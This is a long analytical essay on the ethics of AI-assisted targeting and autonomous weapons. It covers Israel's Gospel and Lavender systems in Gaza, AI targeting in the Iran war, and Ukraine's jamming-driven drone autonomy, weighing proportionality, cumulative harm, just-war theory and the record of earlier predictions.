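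When the Israeli army ran low on the targets it had spent years compiling, the Gospel could quickly supply hundreds more, according to the NZ Herald. An officer quoted by Bo and Dorsey said that if a strike on a junior militant fell through, the people choosing whom to bomb moved on, because "the targets never end".

When commanders run short of targets, they have to decide whether to stop, ask for more time, or lower the standard for what counts as a target, and their superiors can see which they choose. If software keeps supplying new targets, the campaign can continue without anyone deciding that it should.

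A shortage of targets is a crude moral restraint. It protected guilty and innocent people alike, and it would equally have held back an army trying to stop a massacre. An army that runs out of good targets may also attack bad ones. Sylvia wrote for RUSI that the Israeli army apparently turned to more "dynamic" strikes, meaning attacks on targets that appear unexpectedly, as it used up its stored targets. These strikes leave less time to estimate civilian deaths. A planned strike on a target that software found weeks earlier could easily be safer.

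A return to scarce targets is therefore undesirable, but scarcity limited the pace of attacks, and somebody now has to limit it deliberately. Genuine review would partly do this. An army that required eight hours of checking for each name could not attack faster than its reviewers worked, however many names the software produced.

### Adding up the strikes

The law of war requires armies to judge proportionality one attack at a time. An army can meet that requirement in thousands of attacks and still do more total harm than its aims could justify.

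By mid-December 2023 Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). At about the same time, Renic and Schwarz's *Inhuman-in-the-loop* put the number of Palestinians killed at over 18,000. That averages less than one death per target, and the dead included fighters. An officer who saw only this average would not be alarmed, although the total was catastrophic for a territory of about 2.2 million people. The average also hides the strikes on crowded houses, which killed far more people per strike.

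If the army had attacked all 37,000 people on Lavender's list and killed 15 civilians each time, as officers said the rules at one point allowed, 555,000 civilians would have died, about a quarter of Gaza's population. At the lower reported limit of five, the total would be 185,000. These limits were maximums, and the army killed far fewer people. But no one could think either total proportionate to the benefit of removing Hamas's junior ranks, so whoever set the limits cannot have considered how many people were on the list.

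Harm can also grow faster than the number of strikes. After the first strike near a hospital, its doctors can treat the few people wounded. After the fiftieth, the wards are full and people die of wounds they would have survived a week earlier. A family that loses its home can move in with relatives until the relatives' house is destroyed too. Each officer may estimate the harm of his own strike fairly but leave out how much worse it makes the harm from other strikes.

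Scale can also raise or lower the military advantage of each strike. Killing one junior fighter among 30,000 achieves almost nothing, and killing a hundred scattered ones may achieve little more if others replace them. Destroying a whole battalion, however, may end an attack on a town. Judging strikes together therefore does not always favour restraint, because it could justify some campaigns whose individual strikes look pointless.

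*Jus ad bellum* includes a test of whether a whole war does more harm than its aims warrant. Governments are responsible for applying that test, and they tend to do so before the fighting starts, if at all. The officer approving strikes has neither the information nor the authority to apply it. Nobody between them is responsible for tracking the total harm, and faster targeting makes this gap more dangerous because more harm accumulates before anyone meets to discuss it.

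Slowing the software would not close that gap by itself, but a rule about when to pause and count the harm might. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that grave civilian harm should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. His rule responds to single disasters, so covering cumulative harm would also require a trigger based on totals, such as a government review after every thousand strikes.

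### The time that precautions take

Bo and Dorsey object to speed on legal grounds, because the precautions that the law requires take time. They quote a source who said that the army sometimes saved work by bombing based on a wide estimate of a phone's position instead of finding a more exact one, and that this killed civilians. They add that people can decide too fast to take these precautions with or without software.

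Critics also challenge the military case for haste. Armed forces want to complete the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting faster than the enemy, but critics say this model came from air combat and suits crowded cities poorly. Soldiers who wait often see more and have more options, including ways to attack without killing bystanders.

The argument still holds in part even if a person truly approves every target, because verifying that a man is a fighter is only the first precaution. Someone may also have to watch his house, wait until he is alone, or save a guided bomb for him. Suppose an army has ten drones that can each watch four houses a day. It can watch every house if it attacks 40 a day, but if it uses software to attack 400, it will bomb 360 without watching them first, even though an officer has carefully confirmed every name. The army might then say that watching those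 360 was not feasible, but it was infeasible only because the army chose to attack so many.

An army can avoid this by attacking targets more slowly than it finds them. It can generate a thousand names today and attack ten this week. Bo and Dorsey doubt that it will, because people tend to act even when waiting would be better, and a long list gives them constant chances to act. Psychologists know this tendency well, but Bo and Dorsey cite no measurement of it among targeting officers. A long list does not lead to an attack on everyone, since by Kochavi's figures the army left half of the new targets alone in 2021. But it still attacked as many new targets in a day as it had once found in a year.

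Long target lists create another problem, which approving each name does not solve. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software decides what people look at first. An officer may make good decisions on every case he sees and never learn what the program ranked at the bottom, such as a different reading of the evidence or a more important target. The article proposes that armies require their systems to show alternatives and uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

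### Killing as a system

Renic and Schwarz (2023) make the most ambitious argument, which does not depend on mistakes or totals. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, they argue that killing becomes more morally dangerous as it becomes more systematic, meaning organised around classifying, calculating and optimising. They say such violence encourages people to see targets as interchangeable members of a category and leaves those who kill little room for judgement. The article is about autonomous weapons, but *Inhuman-in-the-loop* extends the argument to the Gospel, whose purpose and result, they write, is "target expansion, not refinement".

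Their evidence is historical. In the Boer War, British commanders measured their drives against guerrillas by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American leaders judged progress by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers under pressure to raise the count came to regard almost anyone in peasant clothing as a possible enemy. The American drone programme began with a promise to attack confirmed top-level terrorists but moved on to far less important men. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

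These cases show that armies which reward numbers tend to widen the definition of the enemy. Abraham's sources said the same happened with Lavender when targets ran short. The cases are weaker evidence about software, because nobody in Vietnam had a program that ranked suspects, and colonial armies often meant to punish whole populations from the start. Renic and Schwarz accept that not every system is harmful, that the rules of war are themselves systematic, and that autonomous killing is not morally close to genocide.

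They also have to answer Arkin's point that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage. They agree, but reply that defenders of these weapons forget the atrocities committed coldly, by people following a procedure. A faster procedure reduces atrocities of rage only if the people who set its rules are calmer than the soldiers they replace, and the officers who spoke of revenge in October 2023 were working inside the system.

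Renic and Schwarz cite John Emery's phrase "meaningful inefficiencies" for delays in war that give people time to think about what they are doing. Having to telephone a lawyer or wait an hour for a photograph may stop a bad strike, even though nobody designed the delay for that purpose. This is a good reason to check what effect a delay has before removing it, but not every delay should be kept, because some only leave a threatened town waiting for help.

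If reviewers treat each target as an individual, the charge of detachment does not apply to that army at that time. Renic and Schwarz would answer that reviewers cannot keep doing so at such a pace. An army could test that prediction by comparing how often its officers reject proposed targets in the first month and in the sixth.

### More targets, or a shorter war?

The simplest defence of fast, large-scale target generation is that finding more lawful targets is not wrong. If a fighter is a lawful target, and the attack on him is careful and proportionate, it does not become wrong because the army found him quickly or found many others. An army fighting for a just cause has reason to welcome the extra targets. This defence is sound for each attack considered individually, and it is a good answer to the objection that large numbers are sinister in themselves. But it assumes that the attacks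 are careful and proportionate, and high numbers make both harder to achieve.

Defenders also argue that speed shortens wars, which would save lives on both sides. Kochavi told Ynet that one of his generals had insisted that AI doesn't win wars, and that after the 2021 operation he asked him, "So, what were you saying?" But that operation did not prevent the much larger war two years later, in which the Israeli army had far more targets and fought for about two years. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, who says leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nobody knows how long either war would have lasted at a slower pace. But the cases show that finding targets quickly is not enough to end a war quickly, so an army cannot justify extra deaths by promising a shorter war unless it explains how the strikes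 would shorten it.

Speed can also free time for checking, if the army lets analysts use the time that way. An analyst who saves an hour sorting photographs can spend it calling an informant. But an army that judges analysts by the number of targets they produce pushes them to spend that hour on another target.

### Rules or software?

The last reply is that permissive rules caused the harm in Gaza and the software was incidental. Its best support is a December 2024 New York Times investigation, which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped choose or vet targets, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. Immediately after the Hamas attack, the army issued an order letting mid-ranking officers put up to 20 civilians at risk in a strike on a wide range of military targets, according to Reuters' *Israeli military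 loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its methods remained lawful.

The order came about two weeks before the army, by Abraham's account, let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking them. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian casualties, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* doesn't break these strikes down by date or by how the army found the targets. Still, the timing suggests that the new rules could produce very deadly strikes before officers were allowed to adopt Lavender's lists unchecked.

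Rules about acceptable civilian deaths probably affected mostly how many civilians died in each strike, while software that finds targets affected mostly how many strikes there were. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and kills two civilians in each, 200 in all. Looser rules that raise the average to ten would bring the total to 1,000. Software that allows 1,000 strikes under the old rules would bring it to 2,000. Both together would bring it to 10,000. Of the 9,800 extra deaths, 7,200 occur only because both changes happened at once, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused them. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* similarly argues that in Gaza, AI did not cause the outcome but amplified existing failures and the speed at which they killed civilians.

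A strike log could test this if it recorded, for each attack, who or what proposed the target, how long the review took, and the expected and actual numbers of civilian deaths. If strikes on targets proposed by software killed as many civilians on average as strikes on targets proposed by informants, in the same week and under the same limit, the software did not make individual strikes worse. If deaths per strike rose and fell with the changing limit that B. described, while the software stayed the same, the rules caused that part of the harm. The software's effect on the number of strikes is harder to isolate, because the army would have to show how many targets its staff could have found without it.

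Shabibi (2026) found in *Maven's dawn* that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, the year Project Maven began. The finding counts against the promise that AI makes strikes safer, though it doesn't establish what caused the increase in harm.

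### Iran

The 2026 war with Iran resembles Gaza in the pace of strikes, but it is not clear that civilians died for the same reasons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and O'Connor gives 13,000 by the end of the first month. After three weeks the American campaign was running at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), which is close to the Israeli rate in the first weeks in Gaza. The Pentagon and Palantir, the company behind the Maven software, declined to comment on how the software had performed, but Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had discussed it earlier. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he says that one person planned about 2,000 targets in two weeks, twice as many as 50 to 100 people had handled in six months before the Iraq war. If that person worked 80 hours,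 each target got less than two and a half minutes. Sankar was selling the product and may have left out people who checked the work afterwards. The strike on the school in Minab shows what a hurried check might miss. According to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports, preliminary findings blamed out-of-date coordinates. Publicly available satellite pictures showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. Old data has misled planners without any AI, as when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. There is also no public evidence that American commanders accepted civilian deaths on the scale reported in Gaza.

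### Mass in Ukraine

Ukraine also fights on an enormous scale, but with cheap drones rather than lists of suspected fighters. Near the front, finding a target is often the easier part, because a soldier in a trench or a truck on a supply road is visibly part of an army, and nobody has to infer it from phone use. The harder part for drone crews is getting through jamming, and software that helps them do so raises the number of hits without adding names to a list of suspects.

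The cumulative objection is therefore weaker there. Ten thousand strikes on soldiers in a belt that most civilians have left do not together ruin a city, and few of the harms to bystanders compound. The objection is stronger again wherever drones reach inhabited places, as they did in the petrol-station attack in Zaporizhzhia and when Russian forces hunted civilians in and around the city of Kherson.

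The systematic-killing objection applies more directly. Ukraine's government publicises a scheme that awards drone units points for confirmed hits and lets them exchange the points for equipment. Renic and Schwarz would see a resemblance to the American body count in Vietnam. The Ukrainian scheme is less dangerous because crews usually have video of what they hit, which makes it harder to claim a farmer as a fighter, and because the fighters mostly wear uniforms. But a wounded soldier crawling away is also easy to film and hit, and rewarding the hit gives the pilot one more reason not to ask whether the soldier is still fighting.

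## Does it matter to the ethics of Ukraine's drones that its war is defensive?

The fact that Ukraine is defending itself matters a great deal to whether Ukrainians may kill Russian soldiers, but much less to whether software may choose which ones. Most arguments from self-defence justify fighting hard but don't answer the objections to autonomy. The arguments from jamming and the safety of drone crews do bear on autonomy, but they support terminal guidance much better than they support drones that search an area for targets.

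Few people outside Russia and its allies dispute that Ukraine is defending itself. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed its support for Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity by 107 votes to 12. The Assembly was more divided than in earlier votes, and 51 states abstained, including the United States (Massoud 2026, *UN General Assembly backs resolution for lasting peace in Ukraine*), but this does not change the fact that Russia invaded Ukraine.

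### Do the same rules bind both sides?

The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the traditional answer in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought people should judge a war's cause and its conduct separately. Political leaders are responsible for the cause. Soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, because they threaten each other and did not make the decision to fight. Walzer would therefore not call an invading gunner a murderer for killing within the rules of war, but he would call a defender one for shooting prisoners.

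On this view, Ukrainian and Russian drones must meet the same standard. If an area-hunting drone cannot recognise a soldier who surrenders, neither army may send it where soldiers are likely to surrender. If a Ukrainian pilot may let software finish an attack on a truck he has marked, a Russian pilot may too.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejected this equality in *Killing in War* (2009). A bank robber does not gain the right to shoot a guard just because the guard has drawn a gun. For McMahan, a person is *liable* to attack, meaning that killing him does not violate his rights, if he is responsible for an unjustified threat to others. A soldier resisting an invasion poses a justified threat, so an invader who kills him wrongs him, even if the invader obeys every rule of war. Fear, propaganda or conscription may excuse the invader, but they do not make the killing permissible.

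On McMahan's view, an aggressor does wrong by killing defenders with drones, whether or not the drones are autonomous. A Russian drone that a pilot steers all the way into a Ukrainian trench kills people who had done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and a more accurate drone kills more of them. Arkin defends autonomous weapons on the ground that they might break the rules of war less often than soldiers do, but that does little to justify their use by an army that does wrong even when it follows the rules.

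McMahan also wanted soldiers to ask whether their war was just and to refuse to fight if it was not. Software cannot refuse, so each pilot replaced by an autonomous weapon is one fewer person who might. Losing that safeguard may matter little in a defensive war, but a weapon built for a just war would also work in an unjust one.

Yet McMahan did not want the law to favour the just side. Almost every army believes it is in the right, so both sides would claim the extra freedom. The two views therefore lead to much the same rules for drones and differ mainly over how to judge the people who launch them.

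### Attackers are liable to attack

If McMahan is right, a Russian soldier in an occupied Ukrainian village is liable to be killed, so he has no grounds for complaint when a Ukrainian pilot attacks him.

The fact that Ukraine is defending itself does not answer the dignity objection, which Asaro and Heyns meant to cover legitimate targets too. A soldier who has lost his right not to be attacked can still object to the means, as he could if the defending army used poison gas. A supporter of autonomous weapons can reply that software is not like gas, because the soldier dies from the same explosion whether a person or software selects him. That may be a good reply, but it applies equally to Russian drones, so it does not depend on Ukraine's war being defensive.

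Liability also varies between soldiers and can end. A man whom the occupation authorities conscripted in Donetsk is less responsible for the invasion than a volunteer who signed up for the money, and McMahan thought defenders might have to accept some extra risk to spare people who bear little responsibility, such as child soldiers. In 2010 the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that if a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable, many civilians who pay for or supply the war are liable too, and if it takes a lot, many soldiers are not. Neither a pilot nor a program can determine how responsible a man is, so both go by the traditional categories of uniforms and vehicles.

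Of the people the software targets, only those it identifies correctly are liable to attack, and a just cause doesn't make it any better at identifying them. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That figure measures the model's certainty about military vehicles, but not how often it mistakes a farm truck for one.

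The justice of Ukraine's cause does not affect what share of a drone's targets are civilian, but the place where the drone is used does. Suppose a program flags 80 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. On a supply road where 95 vehicles in 100 are military, it flags an average of 76 military vehicles and 0.25 civilian ones for every 100 that pass. On a road further back, where only ten in 100 are military, it flags eight military vehicles and four or five civilian ones, so more than a third of its targets are wrong.

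The invader can also make the errors worse. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in 2025, Russia put tyres and different coats of paint on its aircraft, which may confuse software that identifies planes by comparing them with stored pictures. Snow can have a similar effect on a model trained on too few snowy images. Alexander Blanchard, who co-wrote the SIPRI study, argued in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the technology in itself is unlikely to be able to tell civilians from soldiers on complex modern battlefields.

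### Does a just cause allow more harm to civilians?

Under the law and in Walzer's view, a war's purpose does not affect proportionality, so the military advantage of destroying a bridge counts the same for both armies. McMahan thinks a military advantage has moral value only if it helps to achieve something good. In his view, destroying the bridge may justify some civilian deaths if it helps to stop an invasion, but hardly any if it helps the invasion.

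If that is right, Ukraine may accept more unintended harm than Russia may for the same military result. But this allowance covers only harm that Ukraine cannot reasonably avoid. Suppose area-hunting drones could destroy 100 trucks but would kill ten civilians, while crews using lock-on could destroy the same trucks and kill two. Even if stopping the trucks justified ten deaths, using the area-hunting drones would cause eight unnecessary ones.

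A commander also cannot tell whether his drones meet a more generous limit if he does not know how often they mistake a farm truck for a military vehicle.

Most Ukrainian front-line drones fly over Ukraine, including the parts Russia occupies, so the civilians at risk from their mistakes are largely Ukrainian. Some philosophers think people may have to bear more of the risk from a defence that benefits them. Villagers under occupation do stand to gain if Ukraine wins, but nobody has asked them whether they accept that risk, and a government that fights to protect its citizens has a special reason not to try out unproven software on them. This applies to the tests in Crimea that Fedorov described in July 2026. Ukraine says the people who live there are its own, so its defensive cause gives it more reason to be careful there.

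### When nothing else gets through the jamming

An army can sometimes justify using a weapon with a moral drawback if the task is important enough and no better weapon can do it. For Ukraine, the invasion makes the task important, and jamming removes many of the alternatives. Because jamming is also the reason drones need any autonomy, the lack of an alternative directly answers the objection to autonomy.

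Walzer's approach makes necessity the same for both sides, since a Russian crew whose drones keep crashing has the same practical problem as a Ukrainian one. On McMahan's approach, necessity differs because Russia can stop attacking, an alternative Ukraine lacks.

The argument is strong for terminal guidance, because drones without it mostly miss and the pilot still chooses the target. It is weaker for software that chooses the target. An advocate of area-hunting drones has to show that lock-on, fibre-optic cable and relay drones are not enough, and area-hunting drones mainly save personnel. "Walrus", a mathematician who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that one operator could control strikes on several targets at once, a significant advantage for an army short of soldiers. That is a serious but different reason, and lock-on also saves personnel by making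 pilots easier to train and reducing the number of drones needed.

The claim that Ukraine has no adequate alternative to letting software choose targets is weak for now, because human pilots are a better alternative wherever they have a link to the drone. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, speaking anonymously, said that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect things that sharp-eyed pilots could see. "The AI was trained on this data," he said of footage of Russian tanks, but it still missed a lot. He thought it was only a matter of time before the models improved.

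Interception is the clearest case of necessity. A Shahed has nobody on board and is heading for a city, and a pilot has little time to hit it. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* puts the success rate of AI-assisted interceptors as high as 95 per cent and credits interceptors with nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills. The outlet belongs to the Ukrainian state, which has an interest in reporting good figures. The moral case would hold even at a much lower rate, because the dignity objection does not apply when the target is a machine, and the main danger is to people living where the debris falls.

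### The duty to spare one's own soldiers

Strawser derived a duty to use drones from his principle of unnecessary risk, but that duty applies only to just actions. A government waging an unjust war can't use the principle to justify its use of drones, and it can protect its soldiers by bringing them home.

In his post on the Blog of the APA, Riesen raised a doubt about extending Strawser's principle to autonomous weapons by asking whether anything could be safer than bombing an enemy "from a bunker in Nevada". Autonomy probably could not have made those American crews safer. It can protect Ukrainian crews, because they work within reach of the enemy, and Russia's drone unit Rubicon has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority. A drone that needs no radio link lets its crew launch from further back and stay hidden. Strawser's principle is therefore a stronger argument for autonomy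 in Ukraine than in the wars he was writing about.

Strawser still thought the objections to autonomous weapons outweighed his principle. Walzer had earlier argued that soldiers must accept some danger to reduce the danger to civilians. His example was Free French airmen who bombed targets in occupied France from very low altitude, taking greater risks so that they would kill fewer French civilians. If a Ukrainian crew moves ten kilometres further back and relies on software that makes more mistakes near a village, the crew becomes safer by putting the villagers in more danger. Terminal guidance shifts less risk to civilians, at least when the pilot marks the target from close by.

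Riesen defended his extension of the principle to guilt by arguing that it is better for many people to share the blame for a mistaken killing. He reasoned that bearing twice the blame is more than twice as bad, just as it is worse for one person to suffer 100 units of pain than for 100 people to suffer one unit each. Riesen also answered the worry that people who share blame take less care, saying that this could not change how an autonomous weapon behaves. That is true, but sharing blame may well make the people who decide where to launch the weapon less careful.

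Riesen's argument applies only to weapons that follow the laws of war, including the rules on surrender, at least as well as piloted weapons do on average. Nobody has publicly shown that Ukraine's area-hunting drones meet that standard. The figures that Ukrainian officials and manufacturers publicise are mostly hit rates, and they do not measure whether software attacks people who have surrendered more often than pilots do. So by Riesen's test, the safety of its soldiers gives Ukraine a reason to keep developing these drones but does not yet support using them against people.

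### If the country's survival is at stake

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." He added that international humanitarian law will always clash with that to some extent. It is plausible that threatened countries will act this way, but that does not show they would be right to.

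Walzer argued that a political community may override even the rights of innocent people in a *supreme emergency*, when the danger it faces is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He thought the deliberate bombing of German cities might have been defensible after the fall of France, when Britain stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and could strike back only with bombers. But Britain went on bombing after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war, and most of the German civilians killed in the raids died in those later years, when that justification no longer applied.

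Ukraine came closest to meeting Walzer's conditions in the first weeks of the invasion, when Russian columns were advancing on Kyiv and it did not yet have AI-guided drones. The threat to the country remains grave in 2026, but a war in its fifth year fits poorly with an exception that depends on imminent disaster. Walzer was also hesitant to extend the exception from Nazism to the defeat of a single state, though he was inclined to do so.

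Even if Ukraine met both conditions, the exception would apply poorly to its drones. It requires that the forbidden means be likely to avert the disaster, and nobody has shown that letting software choose targets would save Ukraine when letting it only finish attacks would not. Azhnyuk predicts such an emergency in warning that Ukraine would lose if only Russia let AI decide. Evidence that Russian units with autonomous weapons were breaking through against equally equipped Ukrainian pilots would strengthen that prediction.

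The exception is also a strange defense for supporters of these weapons to use, because Walzer held that leaders who invoke it still do wrong and must bear the guilt. Anyone who relies on it therefore accepts the objection to autonomy and argues only for overriding it temporarily, a step that defending terminal guidance does not require.

### Ethics under invasion

Ukrainians who build and fly drones tend to raise practical concerns first. The independent outlet Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, manufacturers, military insiders and analysts. Its sources said that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, were uneasy about fully autonomous weapons, especially if false positives could lead to friendly fire. "Jack", who programs drones for the National Guard, said that systems that search, decide and attack without supervision were still extremely hard to make reliable at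 scale.

Commanders' fear of hitting their own side gives them a selfish reason to keep people choosing targets, which may last longer under pressure than a moral one. But that fear doesn't apply far behind Russian lines, where there are no Ukrainian troops to hit by mistake and there may be many civilians. It also doesn't protect a Russian soldier who is trying to surrender.

Ukraine requires a human to verify the target but has no wider official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, according to UNITED24 Media. Manufacturers still expect people to decide whether to strike, even as reconnaissance drones begin to fly without operators, according to RBC-Ukraine.

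Hoskins calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators feel constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He says that a pilot who disagrees with the AI and turns out to be right changes nothing in the end, but the disagreement matters to anyone the pilot decided not to kill. His criticism also fits target lists better than it fits most Ukrainian drones. A pilot using terminal guidance marks the target before the software does anything, so he has no machine's advice to defer to at that point.

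### How Ukraine voted

Ukraine does not appear to be seeking an exemption, judging by its record at the UN. None of the General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 put a ban to a vote.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Neither against nor abstaining |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
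| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Neither against nor abstaining |

The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes the 2023 resolution, which asked the Secretary-General for a report. Russia voted against it and Israel abstained. Ukraine either voted for it or was among the 16 of the UN's 193 members that did not vote.

In 2024 the resolution set up informal consultations in New York. Human Rights Watch (2024) listed Ukraine among the abstentions, along with Israel and five NATO members on the alliance's eastern edge (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania). It remarked that many of the abstaining states had invested heavily in military AI. Fear of Russia would explain the eastern European abstentions at least as well, though a vote doesn't record a state's reasons.

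By December 2025 Poland was the only one of those eastern states still abstaining on the resolution, which encouraged governments to finish work on the elements of a possible instrument, with a view to future negotiations. Russia, Israel and the United States voted against it. Ukraine almost certainly voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Ukraine as the sole abstention on one resolution about outer space and as a vote against another at the same meeting, so its delegates were present. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, also counted Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one when treaty talks in Geneva stalled in November 2026.

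Ukraine's support for common rules suggests that it does not want one rule for defenders and another for invaders. But it may support them because it expects any treaty to permit what it does now, since terminal guidance leaves the choice of target to a pilot.

### If Russia does the same

Both armies use lock-on drones, and each learns from the other's lost drones. Hipp said his company had collected a lot of data from Russia's ZALA attack drones and had watched their AI get better.

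This makes it doubtful that Ukrainian restraint would have kept Russia from building area-hunting drones. Russia had its own reasons to build them, since Ukraine also jams drones, and there is no public evidence that the alleged test near Bakhmut gave it the idea. The precedent may matter more to other countries. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argued that wars like those in Ukraine and Gaza serve as testing grounds that help to normalise automated warfare. Ukraine's example could do more to normalise it than Russia's, because governments that would be embarrassed to copy an invader could cite a country defending itself.

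One test of a rule is whether Ukraine could accept it if Russia followed it too. A rule that lets software finish an attack on a military vehicle that a pilot has marked passes, or at least allows little that missiles don't already do. A rule that lets a country send drones to hunt people if it is defending itself fails, because every government would say it was defending itself. Russia's delegate already used that language when he explained his vote to the First Committee in 2023. He said autonomous weapons could play an important role in defence and in fighting terrorists, and could outperform a human operator and make fewer errors. He opposed both a treaty and a moratorium.

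Ukrainians can fairly ask why their soldiers should die to preserve a standard that the invader ignores. The precedent argument does not fully answer this, since one country would bear the losses for everyone's benefit. The argument is stronger if area-hunting drones would save few Ukrainian lives that lock-on does not already save, and it would weaken if the software became much better than the pilots.

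### If Israel says the same

Israel also describes its war in Gaza as self-defence after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Someone can accept that Israel had a right to respond and still reject how it responded. Anyone who argues that Ukraine's cause justifies its drones therefore has to explain why Israel's cause would not justify Lavender.

One argument is that Israel's war was unjust from the start, or became unjust as the destruction grew. But this will persuade only people who already agree about the war, and Israel's supporters can say that 7 October showed a threat to Israel's survival too.

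The better explanation has little to do with either country's cause. Ukraine's pilots mostly attack soldiers and vehicles they can see, while the Israeli army, according to Abraham's sources, bombed people at home because software had classified them as fighters. Israel also controlled the air over Gaza and was not losing most of its weapons to jamming, so it could not claim to have no other way to hit its targets.

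Swapping the two countries' methods shows how much these differences matter. Suppose Ukraine rated everyone in occupied Melitopol by their phone use, listed those who resembled known collaborators with the Russian army, and bombed their homes at night, allowing up to 15 civilian deaths per target. Its war would still be defensive, but the bombing would be as wrong as critics say Israel's was. If an Israeli crew instead marked a rocket launcher in an empty field and let software steer the drone for the last 500 metres, even people who condemn the whole war in Gaza would struggle to say what was wrong with using the software.

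## Which earlier predictions did the two wars bear out?

The wars bore out the prediction that jamming would push armies towards autonomy. They partly supported warnings about cheap weapons and careless approval, and they have not tested the claim that machines would fight more lawfully than soldiers. Most writers did not foresee that the first big moral controversy would be about lists of names, or that autonomy would arrive as software added to cheap drones.

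### How to score a prediction

*The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey 2012) warned of "a factory of death". Eleven years later, as Renic and Schwarz note, officials compared the Gospel to a target production "factory". Sharkey meant robots that would let rich countries fight without risk to their own soldiers, whereas the Gospel produced lists for human officers, so the similar wording looks like a prediction only in hindsight.

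Failed predictions are also easy to forget. The article in which Sparrow predicted the effects of jamming opened with the American army's plan to have a "robot army" ready by 2012, a goal it did not meet.

The table below therefore quotes each prediction from its original text and sets a test it could have failed. Writers used all nine as reasons for or against autonomous weapons, and many were critics, including Sparrow in a later article, *Robots and respect* (2016). More than 34,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which inspired Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The main prediction in favour of the weapons comes from Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Another prediction comes from an article by Sharkey that Scientists for Global Responsibility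 uploaded in 2019, though it probably dates from the late 2000s.

| Prediction | What would confirm it | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, 2007: the link to the operator is "an obvious weak point", so armies will want weapons that work without it | Armies that face jamming let software take over from the operator | Borne out |
| Sparrow, 2007: the decision to fire "will eventually be given over to machines" | Armies routinely let weapons attack targets that nobody has approved | Partly right |
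| Sharkey, late 2000s: deployment will "happen piecemeal", with "little warning" | Armies add autonomy in small steps, and the public learns late | Partly right |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015: the weapons will become "ubiquitous and cheap" | Many armies, and eventually terrorists, have them | Partly right |
| Sharkey, 2012: robots "cannot discriminate between combatants and non-combatants" | No weapon in use can do it reliably | Partly right |
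| Arkin, 2010: machines "can perform more ethically than human soldiers" | Machines kill fewer people unlawfully than soldiers doing the same job | Untested |
| Asaro, 2012: a person approving a stream of targets "may be no better than an automaton" | Reviewers approve targets without judging them | Partly right |
| Sparrow, 2016: robots will "lower the threshold of conflict and make war more likely" | A government starts a war it would have avoided if its soldiers had to take the risk | Untested |
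| Scientific American, after July 2015: there will be "no one to hold responsible" | An autonomous weapon kills wrongly and nobody can fairly answer for it | Failed in the best-documented case |

These verdicts depend on disputed evidence, especially for Gaza, and two wars are a small sample. A war at sea might give different results.

### Jamming and the pull towards autonomy

By 2016 Sparrow had identified three pressures towards autonomy. Enemies could cut the radio link, combat might become too fast for human reactions, and human crews were expensive and made mistakes when bored. The radio link mattered most in Ukraine. Pilots can usually react fast enough to steer a drone into a truck, but they lose the video feed before the drone reaches it. The need for crews also creates pressure towards autonomy, though Ukraine is short of soldiers more than of money to pay them.

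Sparrow was thinking mainly of long-range drones that pilots control through satellites, but his reasoning also applies in Ukraine, where the crucial link is often a short one between a small drone and a pilot near the front.

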